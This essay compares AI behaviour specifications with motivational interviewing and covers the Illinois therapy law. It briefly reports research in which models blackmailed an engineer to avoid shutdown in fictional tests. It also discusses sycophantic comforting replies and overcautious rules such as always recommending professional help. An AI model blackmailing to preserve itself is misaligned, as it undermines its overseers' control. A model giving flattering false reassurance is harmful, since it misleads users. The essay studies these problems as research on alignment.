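Respect for autonomy is where the companies' guidelines most closely match motivational interviewing. OpenAI argues that if it trained its models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging moral questions for an enormous number of people. A counselor wouldn't need this reason, because misjudging what is good for a client harms one person, whereas a developer can repeat the same misjudgment in millions of conversations.

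The guidance only partly matches MI's practice of asking permission before offering information or advice. Both companies discourage lecturing, but Anthropic also wants Claude to volunteer useful information that the user didn't ask for. Suppose someone wants help wording a resignation letter and mentions that their annual bonus arrives next week. A strict MI counselor would first ask whether they wanted to hear a thought about timing. Claude should probably mention that they could lose the bonus by resigning before it is paid, because the information is short, easy to ignore and obviously something they would want.

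The largest gap in these specifications is the lack of a planned ending. MI usually lasts a few sessions, and both sides know it will end. A general assistant is always available, and an instruction to encourage people to see their friends doesn't help it recognize when repeated conversations about the same problem are no longer useful. A specification could ask the model to suggest reviewing whether the conversations are helping if someone has returned to the same worry every night for two weeks, but that requires memory, and some users would find it intrusive.

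Selective reflection is the MI element that fits these specifications worst. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec lists selective emphasis among the ways a model could steer users toward its own agenda, and an MI counselor deliberately emphasizes some of what a client says over the rest. Selective reflection is compatible with the Model Spec if the agenda is the user's, as when a smoker asks for help quitting, but not when someone asking for a recipe mentions in passing that they smoke.

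### When people want an answer

Few requests to an assistant come from someone who is ambivalent about a change. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI and Harvard, classified about 2 percent of messages as relationships and personal reflection. Most people wanted information, advice or a piece of writing.

Reflecting such a question back can be evasive. If someone asks whether two medicines are safe together, "You're worried about mixing them" is an accurate reflection but doesn't help. ELIZA could only reflect, whereas a current model can usually answer, so it is withholding information if it reflects the question instead.

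MI does allow for this, because its rule about permission covers advice the client hasn't requested, and a person who asks a question has already given permission. Problems arise when a developer copies MI's habits without the conditions under which counselors use them.

### Specifying techniques or a disposition

A developer can specify a technique, such as "reflect the user's feeling before giving advice", or a disposition, such as "care about what happens to the user". Miller and Rollnick decided that the disposition was essential for counselors, and that using the techniques of motivational interviewing without its "spirit" was not motivational interviewing.

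The argument for specifying techniques is mostly practical. A tester can read a transcript and see whether a reflection came before the advice. Companies can fix a faulty rule without changing anything else, and outsiders can hold them to their rules. It is much harder to check from one conversation whether a model cares about a user, or even to agree on what that would mean.

Techniques fail when a situation differs from the one their author had in mind. An assistant can also easily follow a technique without achieving its purpose. The second MIBot, for example, reflected more often than the first but did not increase smokers' confidence by more.

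Anthropic also worries that training a model on a narrow rule may teach it something broader that nobody intended. Its example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses an emotional topic. A model trained to follow this rule even where it doesn't serve the person may come to put protecting itself ahead of helping people, including in replies that have nothing to do with emotions. The worry applies more to models than to people because training changes the model itself, while a counselor could follow a rule they found silly and remain the same person.

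Specifying a disposition is difficult because a counselor's compassion is partly a feeling, and a developer can't give a model feelings by describing them. For a model, a disposition can only mean a consistent pattern of behavior across many situations, including ones it wasn't trained on. The choice between specifying techniques and dispositions therefore depends partly on whether training can produce such a pattern.

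### What training on character achieves

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report some of the best evidence that it can. Anthropic had found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers compared several ways of training this out of older Claude models:

| Training material | Result |
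|---|---|
| Cases much like the test | Misbehavior on the test fell, but separate audits did not improve |
| Conversations advising people on ethical dilemmas | Misbehavior on the test fell to about zero |
| Documents about the constitution, with stories of AIs behaving well | Misbehavior fell by more than a factor of three |

In the advice conversations, a human faced the dilemma and the model only helped that person think. After training on them, the model behaved better when it faced a dilemma of its own. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the conversations worked because they taught ethical reasoning and not just correct answers. Training on cases like the test generalized less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained that way, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models did.

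Anthropic gives a similar reason for explaining its intentions at length in the constitution. It thinks the explanations make training more likely to produce good values. The experiments fit this belief, but they measured blackmail and similar misconduct. They don't show whether the same training makes a model less likely to flatter someone or to become the only one they talk to.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was more cautious in *Interpretability team priorities update*, a note of December 2026. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some materials generalized and others didn't. A developer therefore can't write "care about the user's long-term interests", train on a few thousand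 examples and assume the model will show that care in every context. A model that shows care when someone mentions grief might show none when they ask for a spreadsheet at four in the morning for the tenth night in a row.

Models can also depart from their written standards in ordinary use. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements about how they should behave, using the developers' own models as judges. It found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent. A judge that favors its own developer's outputs would understate the gaps. The tested models are now old, but the method would work equally well on the October 2026 Model Spec.

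In the experiment by Bak and colleagues, samples of real counseling changed a model's replies more than a description of MI did. They prompted a small model rather than training one, so the result may not carry over to larger models or to training. Still, it suggests that choosing and writing example conversations deserves as much attention as writing the statement of values.

### Three rules and one upset user

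The difference between the approaches is easiest to see in an example. Suppose a user whose father died in March has just wiped the father's old laptop with a program that overwrites the whole drive, then realized that it held the only videos of him. The user asks, in great distress, whether a recovery company can get the videos back, and the answer is almost certainly no.

Here are three rules a developer might write, with an invented reply that follows each:

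| Rule | Reply |
|---|---|
| **Reflect first:** reflect an upset user's feelings, and ask permission before giving information | "You were trying to clear up, and now it feels as if you've lost him twice. Would it help to talk about what you could do?" |
| **Comfort:** be warm, and leave the user feeling better | "I'm so sorry. Please don't lose hope! Recovery specialists can do amazing things." |
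| **Care:** answer truthfully, with concern for what happens to the user next | "Almost certainly not, and that's a hard answer when they were the only videos of him. Once a program has overwritten the drive, paying a recovery company is very unlikely to help. There may be copies on his phone, in a cloud account or with anyone he sent them to. Shall we list the likely places?" |

The reply under the reflect-first rule would get full marks for fidelity because it contains one complex reflection and one open-sounding question. But it also makes a grieving person ask the same thing twice. They might reasonably conclude that the chatbot doesn't know the answer, or that it is preparing them for very bad news.

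The user would probably like the comforting reply best right after reading it, but it could lead them to pay a recovery company's fee and be disappointed again. Such a reply is sycophantic, even if it is kind, and a developer who trained a model on thumbs-up ratings would get more replies like it.

The reply under the care rule is the best of the three, but the rule doesn't guarantee it. The rule's wording doesn't require the answer to come first, and someone could defend the comforting reply as caring. A model would need examples to learn what the developer meant, particularly ones in which kindness and candor seem to conflict.

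Suppose the user instead writes, "I know they're gone. I just feel sick about it." They have asked nothing, and the reflection is a good reply, while talk of recovery specialists contradicts something they have already accepted. An assistant following the care rule can reflect here and answer directly in the original case, whereas one following the reflect-first rule reflects in both.

One sensible compromise is to combine a broad disposition with a few minimum requirements that can be checked. The rule "If the user asked a factual question, the reply must contain the answer or explain why it can't" would have ruled out the evasive reply, and a tester could check it automatically. It would still have allowed the comforting reply, which gave a false answer.

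### What Illinois counts as therapy

The law also affects which of these replies a developer can choose. In August 2025 Illinois became one of the first US states to restrict AI in therapy, with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. The act defines therapeutic communication as any interaction in a "clinical or professional setting" that is intended to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental, emotional or behavioral health concerns.

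The definition's examples read like a description of active listening. They include interacting with clients to understand or reflect their thoughts, emotions or experiences; offering emotional support, reassurance or empathy to someone in distress; and working with clients on therapeutic goals. Reflecting feelings and offering empathy therefore fall under the definition only in a clinical or professional setting and for that purpose.

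The act allows licensed professionals to use AI for administrative work and some other support, but prohibits them from letting it communicate therapeutically with clients. It also prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. This applies to companies based elsewhere if they offer the service to people in the state. Illinois can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

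The act exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. Its likely effect on four kinds of chatbot is as follows:

| Case | Likely position in Illinois |
|---|---|
| A therapist has a chatbot reflect clients' feelings between sessions | Prohibited |
| A company advertises an AI therapist, with no licensed professional conducting the therapy | Prohibited |
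| A general assistant consoles the user who lost the videos | Probably allowed, since nobody is offering therapy |
| An MI chatbot helps the public to drink less | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because the legislators defined therapy to include services that improve behavioral health, a term that usually covers alcohol and drug problems. The developer could reply that the chatbot is a self-help resource and that the company doesn't present it as therapy. A court might consider how the company advertised it, and whether a program that answers each person individually is "material" in the way a booklet is.

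Under the act, whether a chatbot's statement is lawful depends more on the setting and purpose than on the words. A general assistant that millions of people use without supervision can probably lawfully say "You've been up with him every night, and you're worn out", but a chatbot that a licensed therapist has set up for clients cannot, even if the therapist reads every transcript. The legislators had good reason to stop companies from selling unlicensed therapy, but this part of the act may push people toward products with no clinician involved when they want a chatbot to listen to them.
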